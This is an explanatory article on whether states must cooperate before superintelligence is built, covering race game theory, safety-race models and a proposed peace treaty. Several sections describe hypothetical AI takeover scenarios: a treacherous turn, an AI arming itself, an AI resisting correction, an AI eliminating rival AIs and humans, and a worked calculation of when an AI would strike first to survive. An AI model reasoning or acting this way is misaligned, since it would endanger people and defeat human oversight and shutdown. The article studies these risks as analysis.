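# Must the world cooperate before it builds superintelligent AI?

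## What it would mean for cooperation to come first

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some writers make the cooperation-first claim, which is that states must cooperate globally before anyone builds superintelligence, or the outcome will be adversarial. An adversarial outcome is a violent or disempowering conflict, either between AI and humanity or between states that use AI against one another.

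Opponents of putting cooperation first include people who fear superintelligence as much as the supporters do. Some of them think a superintelligence would treat a united humanity the same as a divided one. Others doubt that states could agree in time, or expect waiting to do harm, for instance by letting a more dangerous government build one first.

The dispute has reached politics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage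 to China". It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly than the White House does. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, this is President Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The Chinese government's text uses "AI" instead, as quoted alongside the American text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

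### Superintelligence, misalignment and decisive advantage

Researchers define superintelligence in slightly different ways. Roussel and colleagues require an AI to outperform humans by a wide margin in virtually all economically relevant domains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds scientific and military ability. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower standard, as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, because AI that is good at AI research could help build a successor that is even better at it, but they consider this highly uncertain. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity's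 position after superintelligence arrives with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users do not want, which is different from making an ordinary mistake. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) illustrates the difference by comparing an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. A trading system that misjudges a share price is like the employee who presents badly, while a misaligned system, like the thief, competently does something its employer would forbid.

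A misaligned AI can do harm without threatening anyone's hold on power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are flawed, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town suffer, but the AI does not try to acquire more computers or stop engineers from switching it off.

Researchers worry more about systems that do such things. The usual reason for expecting these systems is the idea of an instrumental goal, which an agent seeks because it helps with almost any final goal. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In a modest example, the AI company OpenAI had two teams of AIs play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize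 the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith treats the general pattern as an empirical hypothesis, since training might instead produce systems that plan well but never consider plans for gaining power.

A decisive advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate the world completely. It is debatable whether anyone has ever had one. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the first year after it built the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

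*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for the first superintelligence to give its owner such a lead. The gain in military power must be sudden, because rivals can keep pace with a gradual one. It must also undo nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. If both conditions held, the owner could use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, which would make its dominance permanent, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). However, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

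The advantage might also belong to the AI itself. MIRI's researchers write that whoever builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI) does not have it; "rather, the ASI has you". If a state would hold the advantage, its rivals have reason to outrun or attack it. But if the AI would hold it, every government loses, including the one that paid for the system.

### Three strategic situations

Arguments about cooperation between states rely heavily on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts the original story, in which two captured partners in crime must each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. In the version below, two states must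 each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 12 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and B's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 10. Promises do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its own. To get 10 each, the players need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

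The stag hunt looks similar and works quite differently. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman, who call this game a trust dilemma, think it fits the race to superintelligence better, and they give it these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

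Compared with the prisoner's dilemma above, only the reward for racing alone has changed, from 12 to 2. Katzke and Futerman argue that this reward is small because even the winner risks war with its rivals, losing control of its AI, and a seizure of power at home by the few people who command the system. With these numbers, each state does best by matching the other, so the stable outcomes are that both race or both hold back. Both states prefer the outcome in which they both hold back.

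They need enough trust in each other. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is above one ninth, about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, A would need to be more than 50% sure that B would hold back. An agreement therefore requires less trust when racing looks worse compared with restraint.

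Writers disagree about whether states racing to build advanced AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while a post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Much depends on how bad it would be to lose control of the AI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a different formal model.

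In a security dilemma, one side's steps to protect itself make the other side less safe, so both arm. For example, a state might build an AI system to find weak points in its own banks and power stations before hackers do. The same system can find weak points in a neighbour's. The neighbour cannot be sure what the system is for and builds one too, which the first state reads as a sign of hostile intent. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on AI governance, cites a real case in which a US national commission on AI argued that the country could not give up autonomous weapons on its own while its enemies kept theirs. In a stag hunt, such suspicion lowers *p* and can push two states into a race that both would rather avoid.

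### Two arguments for the claim

According to the threat argument, a superintelligence would see a divided, hostile humanity as a danger and act against it, because a species that settles its disputes by force might well use force against a new rival. A peaceful humanity would give the AI less reason to strike first. Some supporters therefore propose a universal peace treaty, partly as a signal to a future superintelligence.

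The race argument is that competition between the states or companies building AI produces systems that are unsafe or built for war, because developers who fear losing skimp on safety and governments rush AI into their armed forces. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI altogether.

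The race argument and the threat argument could each be right without the other, though people often treat them as one. Competition could produce dangerous AI even if that AI ignored how humans treat one another. An AI built by a single careful laboratory with no competitors could still be frightened by human wars. Both arguments start from how humans treat one another, but the threat argument also requires that this conduct affect how an AI would treat humans. Whether humans and an AI could make a deal that both would keep is a separate question. Political scientists' bargaining model of war is relevant to it.

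### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

"Cooperation must come first" can be a stronger or weaker claim. It may mean that cooperation is necessary, so that superintelligence built without it will lead to an adversarial outcome. This would be disproved if superintelligence arrived even once in a divided world without such an outcome. It may also mean that cooperation is sufficient, so that no adversarial outcome will follow once states cooperate. One adversarial outcome in a united world would refute that. A more cautious claim is only that cooperation improves the odds. If it cut the chance of an adversarial outcome from 40% to 30%, for example, it would be well worth having, even though the world would probably avoid that outcome without cooperation and might still suffer it with cooperation.

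Whether a lasting end to war would be enough also depends on which conflict it is meant to prevent. By definition, it would rule out wars between states that use AI. The definition doesn't cover a conflict between humanity and an AI, and people disagree about whether ending war would prevent one.

Someone who thinks cooperation is necessary, and who wants above all to avoid an adversarial outcome, should prefer no superintelligence to one built amid rivalry, however long the wait. Those who think it is only helpful have to weigh its benefits against the harms of delay, and can work on safety domestically in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, urge the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts.

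### How much cooperation

Writers also mean different things by cooperation. The most demanding version is an end to war among all states. A less demanding version is a general settlement between the United States and China, in which the two powers would resolve or shelve their main quarrels while other conflicts might go on. The least demanding is a narrow agreement on AI, which rivals can sign while remaining rivals. One example is a capability cap, which limits how powerful AI systems may become or how much computing power developers may use to train them.

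The arrangement of September 2026 is more modest than any of these. It provides for talks and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents, but neither measure limits what either country may build. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported in mid-November that the governments were still developing the channel.

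Writers also disagree about how many states "global" has to include. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements on AI weapons are useful, because if one country develops them, all the others have a reason to follow. Roussel and colleagues model just two states, reasoning that very few have the computing power and talent to build a superintelligence.

The threat argument supports the most demanding version of cooperation, because a narrow treaty on AI would leave human armies and wars in place for a superintelligence to observe. A narrow agreement could be enough for the race argument if it held.

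Researchers at MIRI accept one version of the claim and reject another. They believe that an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence is necessary for human survival, which is a strong claim about a narrow agreement. But they do not think that peace would make superintelligence safe to build. With anything like current methods, they expect it to cause human extinction whether a company or an army builds it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. They expect the same outcome even if humanity were united, because the AI would still have uses for the resources that people need to live. In their view, even the ban would only buy time to learn how to align a superintelligence, and they could easily see that work taking several generations of researchers.

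## The argument that a superintelligence would see a divided humanity as a threat

Carayannis and Draper made the fullest case for the threat argument in a 2022 article in the journal *AI & Society*, which grew out of Draper's 2020 draft, *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*. They argue that a superintelligence would be catastrophically dangerous if it emerged while war was still a normal part of politics, and that a treaty to end war would reduce the danger.

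War is still normal in their sense, even though governments rarely declare it. The United Nations Charter of 1945 tells states to refrain from force, so they now call their wars "international armed conflicts". Using Wikipedia's list, Draper counted 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people, and nearly 30 million in total.

### War on a state's orders and war on the AI's own account

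Carayannis and Draper describe two ways a superintelligence could end up at war. A government might order it to fight, or it might start a war on its own initiative.

Governments would have strong reasons to give the order. A superintelligence could plan campaigns, break into enemy networks, design weapons and direct drones, and a state with all these abilities might expect to dominate the world. Draper has little doubt that Nazi Germany would have built a superintelligence for attack if it could have, particularly as a last resort when it was losing. Other governments would foresee the danger, and one with nuclear weapons might strike before its rival finished the system.

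The AI might start a war itself if its safeguards failed. Carayannis and Draper draw on the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who compares a superintelligence's position with Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which no higher authority protects anyone from anyone else. An AI in that position might try to protect itself from future attack by gaining power over governments and stopping anyone from building a rival. It could use cyberattacks, rigged elections, coups or open force. Even the quieter methods would give humans grounds for war if they discovered them.

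A superintelligence that fights a war on a state's orders could also start fighting for its own ends. Suppose a state uses a superintelligence to defeat its enemies and then, perhaps during the war, tries to restrict it. By then the AI knows how to fight and controls many of the weapons. Researchers call it a "treacherous turn" when an AI that cooperated while it was weak turns on its makers. Carayannis and Draper think the risk grows after the state wins, because its government is then the main power left that could oppose the AI.

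### How politicians might corrupt an AI's goals

Suppose programmers managed to give an AI goals that served all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, once proposed such a goal, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. It is roughly what humanity would choose if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

Carayannis and Draper expect politicians to interfere with any such goal. Leaders would claim the authority to adjust the system because they had won an election or held a position in a ruling party, and leaders disagree about what sort of people we should wish to be. China's government, for example, would probably want its AI to follow Xi Jinping Thought. Draper's draft also cites nostalgia for the Russian empire and for a mythical America of the 1950s.

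Changing an AI's goals hastily could do damage whatever the new goals were. If programmers made an AI to care about everyone and then altered it to favour one country, its goals would conflict. It would have to decide whether to believe its original programmers or the ones the politicians brought in. It might come to distrust its makers, resist correction and take greater risks. Draper hesitates to call this rebellion, which may be too human an idea, and instead describes a collapse of safeguards that leads to "the ASI retaliating first".

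This part of the argument relies on an old idea of how people would build AI, which Carayannis and Draper take partly from Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which programmers would give the AI an orderly structure of goals. Companies now train neural networks instead. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, developers have no method for giving such a network a particular goal or checking that it has one. A government would have to change an AI's goals indirectly, through training, and might not know what it had changed. The AI could still end up with conflicting goals, but nobody yet knows how to build the reliably altruistic system that politicians would spoil in this argument.

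### Why an AI might arm itself

Carayannis and Draper take their account of why a superintelligence would attack states and rivals mainly from Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that almost any ambitious AI will militarise, meaning it will acquire the means to kill an opponent or "change his will without negotiations", and adopt strategies for winning control of the world. It could do this without building conventional weapons such as tanks. For example, if it used microscopic robots to disarm a country's nuclear missiles, that country would consider this an act of war even if nobody died.

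Turchin and Denkenberger argue that militarisation is an instrumental goal for an AI whose goals cover the whole planet, because it will run into others who can stop it and will need some way to defeat them. Its owners can switch it off, and states have armies and cyberweapons. Other research teams may be a more urgent problem than either, because they could build a second AI that would be harder to fight than an army. They estimate that if 1,000 teams finished at random times over a single year, the second AI would arrive about eight hours after the first. They concede that most real AI teams are not trying to build a general AI, so the gap could be much longer.

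An AI with good intentions might arm itself too. To protect everyone from dangerous AIs, it would need to be able to act everywhere, including in countries that did not want its protection. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such an AI to communism, whose supporters wanted to improve workers' lives but thought it had to prevail worldwide. The Soviet Union then spent a large part of its resources on the Cold War.

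They also explain why armed forces might build the first superintelligence. An AI would probably develop faster by helping its owners gain power than by turning against them early, because they would help it in return and it would not have to escape while improving itself. The owners most interested in such a partnership are likely to be military. An AI developed this way would be better at violence than at negotiation, and would probably use violence to solve its problems. It might never disarm, since it could always imagine another enemy.

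The number of people killed would depend on how far ahead the AI was. An AI with a huge lead might take control without hurting anyone, but one that was only slightly ahead and short of time would probably use cruder methods, such as provoking a nuclear war. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* likewise concludes that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. Carayannis and Draper focus on what they call a "young" superintelligence, which is new and may still be open to influence.

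One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee that militarising could distort its goals, and would therefore hold back. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that foresight may not be enough when there are several rivals. Scientists predicted in the 1940s that a nuclear arms race could produce enough weapons to destroy humanity, and the race went ahead anyway.

Their chapter supports only part of the threat argument. In their account, an AI arms itself because it has rivals, and it would still have human rivals in a peaceful world. The remedies they suggest are a global ban on AI, an internationally controlled "AI nanny" that stops anyone from building dangerous systems, many AIs that keep one another in check, and AIs that do not form new goals. The ban and the nanny would require extensive cooperation, but not an end to war.

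### Totschnig on mutual vulnerability

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI might deliberately try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Most have worried instead that an AI would pursue its assigned goal in a harmful way that its makers had not foreseen. If humans and the AI could each destroy the other, the result could be all-out war. He argues that trying to control an AI could therefore cause the catastrophe its makers wanted to prevent.

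In an earlier article (2019), Totschnig proposed a maxim that Carayannis and Draper quote with approval: "Do not antagonize the superintelligence by treating her like a tool or servant." The maxim is about how humans treat the AI, so people could follow it while fighting one another. They could also break it in a peaceful world by using AIs as servants. To get from Totschnig's argument to a peace treaty, Carayannis and Draper need the further premise that wars between humans affect how an AI expects humans to treat it.

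### The Universal Global Peace Treaty

Carayannis and Draper recommend the Universal Global Peace Treaty, which a working group of academics and peace campaigners has drafted. States that joined would promise not to declare or wage war on one another. The treaty emphasizes nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including any that uses AI. Members would also teach peace in schools and try to gradually reduce deaths from armed conflict. Under an optional protocol, they could agree to settle civil wars through a peace commission.

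A companion Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention would forbid members to develop or keep cyberweapons or "artificial superintelligence weapons", but would apparently let them build a superintelligence for peaceful purposes. It would be hard to distinguish a peaceful superintelligence from a weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any AI that can keep improving itself is a cyberweapon from a legal and military point of view.

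The peace treaty would enter into force once 40 UN members had ratified it, the same number that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines required. That is only about a fifth of the UN's members, and none of the 40 would need to be able to build a superintelligence. Carayannis and Draper accept this, but they think that even if the major powers stayed out, a treaty supported by most UN members could show an AI that humanity valued peace.

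Enforcement would be weakest against the states that matter most, including the United States and China. Members would report violations to the UN, which Carayannis and Draper say could act under Article 2 of its Charter. Article 2 prohibits the use of force, but the power to order states to enforce it belongs to the Security Council, where both countries are among the five permanent members that can veto an order.

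Draper's original version required much less of governments. The main text was largely symbolic, and a state could join by accepting any one of five optional protocols. Under the least demanding, a state promised only not to declare war, which states rarely do anyway. The published version puts the promise not to wage war in the main text. Draper had also hoped to link the treaty to a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, which he expected between 2025 and 2035. The United States had tried something similar in 1946, when it sought to use the arrival of atomic energy to secure a ban on atomic weapons.

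Carayannis and Draper also suggest studying whether a young superintelligence could sign the treaty as a sign of goodwill. If it later tried to seize power, it would be breaking a rule it had accepted, and humans could stop cooperating with it and retaliate together. The threat of retaliation would work only while humans were strong enough to carry it out.

### Why states and an AI might respect the treaty

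Sceptics about international law hold that governments sign treaties when it is convenient and ignore them when it is not. If so, an AI could learn very little from a peace treaty. Carayannis and Draper reply with a theory called conforming instrumentalism. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla developed it from British and American archives while studying why the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect people in wartime. He found that officials considered their national interests but also cared a great deal about reputation. The British thought that a "civilised" state should take the lead. The Americans worried about world opinion and hoped to ratify the conventions before the Soviet Union could win a propaganda victory by doing so first.

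Carayannis and Draper think that the same mixture of motives could lead states to join a peace treaty. They suggest three ways the theory could apply to AI. An AI might absorb its country's commitment to peace. For example, an Icelandic AI might take on the outlook of a country without an army. An AI might also see itself as a member of the international community and want to avoid disgrace. Or it might side with one bloc of countries against another but still respect the treaty because both blocs had signed it.

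The evidence for this is much stronger for states than for AI. Mantilla studied officials whose governments needed allies and had to answer to voters and critics. A superintelligence might need none of these, and disgrace would do it little harm if it did not care about its reputation. Carayannis and Draper partly concede this, writing that the treaty could influence an AI "particularly if it values conforming instrumentalism and peace". They see little hope for much of humanity if an AI views world politics purely as a struggle for power. The Geneva Conventions are also an easier case than a peace treaty, since they limit how states fight without requiring them to give up war.

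At the end of his draft, Draper adapted a US Senate committee's defence of the Geneva Conventions, writing that the treaty would be worthwhile if it made a war involving a superintelligence only 10 percent less vicious for its victims. He suggested that this small difference might persuade an AI not to start a war for world domination. In the published article, he and Carayannis call the treaty "likely the only social measure" that could do so. They do not estimate how likely it is to work, and nobody could derive an estimate from the archives on the Geneva Conventions.

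### The argument step by step

The strongest version of the threat argument combines these sources and does not require an AI to be angry at humans or morally disapprove of them.

1. For some time after it first appears, a superintelligence and humanity will be able to do each other serious harm.
2. An AI that expects humans to attack it has more reason to strike first, and wars between humans give it grounds to expect an attack.
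3. States that are at war, or preparing for it, will train AI to fight other humans, and an AI trained in this way will be readier to use force against humans in general.
4. An AI that tries to do what humanity wants will look for evidence of what that is, and a peace treaty that most states have joined is evidence that humanity wants peace.
5. A lasting peace would make an attack on the AI less likely and reduce the demand for military AI, and the treaty would provide the evidence.
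6. Therefore, a lasting peace before superintelligence arrives would make a war between AI and humanity less likely.

The conclusion is only that peace would help. To show that peace is necessary, a supporter would also have to show that nothing else could prevent such a war.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each describe a different mechanism, and any one of them could work without the others.

| Mechanism | What the AI would have to be like | What humans would have to change | When |
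|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of attack | It seeks to survive, and humans can still harm it | How likely they are to attack it | While it is still vulnerable |
| Habits learned from warring makers | What it learns from military training affects how it treats all humans | What they train it to do | Before and during training |
| A treaty as evidence of what humanity wants | It already wants to do what humanity wants | What they promise, and whether they keep their promises | Before it acts on its conclusions |

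**Fear of attack.** In a divided world, a superintelligence that belongs to one state is a military target for the others, which gives it a more direct reason to worry about human wars than what they reveal about human character. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that a state falling behind might launch a cyber or nuclear attack on its rival's AI facilities, chip factories and scientists. Such an attack could destroy the AI even if the attackers had nothing against it. Peace between the two states would remove much of that danger.

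An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the AI's decision. Suppose it has an 80% chance of surviving if it strikes first. If it waits, it is certain to survive if humans leave it alone, but has only a 40% chance if they attack. Let *q* be the probability that they attack. The AI's chance of surviving if it waits is then (1 − *q*) + 0.4*q*, or 1 − 0.6*q*, which is above 80% when *q* is below one third. If human wars led the AI to put *q* at 50%, it would strike. If a lasting peace brought *q* down to 10%, it would wait.

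Peace would not always make this difference. If a first strike gave the AI a 99% chance of survival and nothing else changed, it would wait only if *q* were below about 1.7%. A treaty between states seems unlikely to give it that much confidence. At the other extreme, an AI that humans could not harm would have no reason to strike in self-defence, however much humans fought each other. Fear of attack therefore matters most while each side is still vulnerable to the other, as in the situation Totschnig describes.

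Even an invulnerable AI with no reason to fear people could treat them as targets out of learned habit, because its makers had trained it to. Carayannis and Draper's account of political corruption is one version of this argument, and Turchin and Denkenberger's expectation that a military AI would prefer violence to negotiation is another. To prevent such habits, peace would have to come before training, because a treaty signed afterwards would not by itself undo what the AI had learned. An agreement to keep AI out of the armed forces might achieve much of the same effect without ending war. Researchers can partly study this mechanism in present models by training them on one kind of harmful behaviour and looking for others.

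**The treaty as evidence.** Of the three mechanisms, this one needs the strongest assumption about the AI, that it already cares what humanity wants. A misaligned AI might understand the treaty perfectly and have no reason to act on it. An AI that did care would presumably look at what states do as well as what they sign. It would know that states had already agreed in the UN Charter to refrain from force, and that tens of millions of people had died in wars since. Carayannis and Draper answer that the Charter does not symbolise peace as strongly as their treaty would. But their treaty would be better evidence than the Charter only if states kept to it.

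### Yudkowsky and Soares on why humans would be dangerous to an AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI researchers who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also think that a superintelligence would have reason to see humans as a threat because of what humans can do, however peaceful they are.

Humans can switch the AI off. Since survival is an instrumental goal, MIRI's researchers expect an AI to treat a shutdown as an obstacle even if it has no human-like survival instinct. Humans could also, in MIRI's words, "threaten an ASI by building a second ASI" with different goals. The existing AI would probably get rid of all its rivals for good if it had an easy way to do so.

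Soares makes the same point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on LessWrong. He writes that a humanity that has just produced one superintelligence "has the potential to cough up another". Even if humans alone could not challenge the AI, another superintelligence they built might. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than monitoring people who were trying to evade its surveillance, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Soares offers this reason in addition to the AI's use for the resources that people need to live.

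This motive does not depend on war, as two imaginary worlds illustrate. In the first, all countries have been at peace for a century and have data centres, chip factories and thousands of AI researchers. In the second, kingdoms fight constantly with swords and have no computers. A superintelligence that appeared in the peaceful world would have to consider that its inhabitants might switch it off or build a rival, while the warring kingdoms could do neither.

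Soares and Yudkowsky do not expect anything else about humans to outweigh this motive. In *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that humans would almost never be the most efficient solution to a problem an AI might have, and that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly.

Some readers of Soares's post thought he had exaggerated the danger humans would pose. One commenter estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources. A very powerful AI would then give up very little by leaving humans alive, and even a slight preference for keeping them could be enough for it to spare them. The same commenter thought a weaker AI was more dangerous to humans, because it might find killing people the easiest way to win a conflict. On this view the rival-AI motive, like the fear of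 attack, is strongest while humans can still seriously harm an AI.

Cooperation could weaken the motive if it changed what humans were able to do. If states dismantled the factories and data centres needed to build a second superintelligence, those states would pose less of a threat to the first. A peace treaty that left these facilities in place would not have that effect, and it might make it easier for states to agree to switch the AI off.

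## The argument that competing states will build dangerous AI

The race argument depends on the competitors' incentives, regardless of how an AI might judge humanity. Each competitor expects a large reward for building superintelligence first, and careful work takes time and computing power. A disaster would harm everyone, including people who had no part in the project. Each competitor therefore has a reason to take less care than they would all choose together.

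Companies already face a mild version of this problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between governments to also make the United States and China more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety research. There may be many more competitors. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

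### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses an early formal model to calculate how much safety competing teams would give up.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
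4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point, which is a small advantage if capabilities range up to 10 but a decisive one if they range only up to 0.5.

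Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and it values winning in a rival's place at *se*. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

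Similar reasoning applies to teams that know only their own capability, *x*, and to teams that know everyone's. In the table, Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams, and *k* is short for *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. If a formula gives a safety level above 1, the team chooses 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster if μ is small | Chance of disaster if μ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
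| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), for μ below *en* | 0 |
| Its own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*), for μ below *k* | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/((*n* + 1)*e*), for μ below *e* | 1 − μ/((*n* + 1)*e*) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/((*n* + 1)*e*μⁿ) |

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and μ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.0. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.5. Subtracting safety from capability gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.5, so A wins, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

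If they can see each other's capabilities, A has to consider that B could drop every precaution and score 1.0. To match that, A must cut its safety level to 0.6, which doubles the chance of disaster to 40%. If B's capability were 1.5, A would have to cut its safety level to 0.1, raising the chance of disaster to 90%. But if B's capability were only 0.4, A could take every precaution.

The next table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have.

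| Teams, enmity and range of capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In these examples, less enmity lowers the risk and more teams raise it. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only when every team is weak, but if they know everyone's, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also cut corners. The last row is an exception, because knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own when skill matters little and enmity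 is low.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows development when they subtract safety from the score, so their model cannot show that it does. The model shows how far competitors might reduce safety if that assumption is right.

### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners on safety. They found that letting rivals see each other's capabilities usually makes the race safer than keeping them private, because states that are far apart in capability compete less. Visibility makes the race more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

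They give an example of the harm secrecy can do. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

States and companies can also watch their rivals and change course, and two models from 2026 take this into account. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. If each can see at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop once the danger outweighs the profit from going further. If news of a stop travels too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. If they also have too little trust that the other will ever stop, they always race until disaster strikes. Faster news does not always help, because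 it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models firms that can pause and restart development. The danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they keep pace with safety research without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable.

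"Low" here means low for the firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms would each increase their profits by 10% a year if they raced, but by only 5% if they slowed down to keep pace with safety research. If racing carried a constant yearly risk of disaster, both would be better off racing unless that risk was above about 5%. The firms count only their own lost profits, and people who might die in the disaster would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

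Openness also makes restraint easier in this model, unlike in the one from 2013. If a firm can hide its latest system for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to maintain. Knowing a rival's capability encourages corner-cutting when each side makes a single choice, but helps both sides hold back when they can keep responding to each other.

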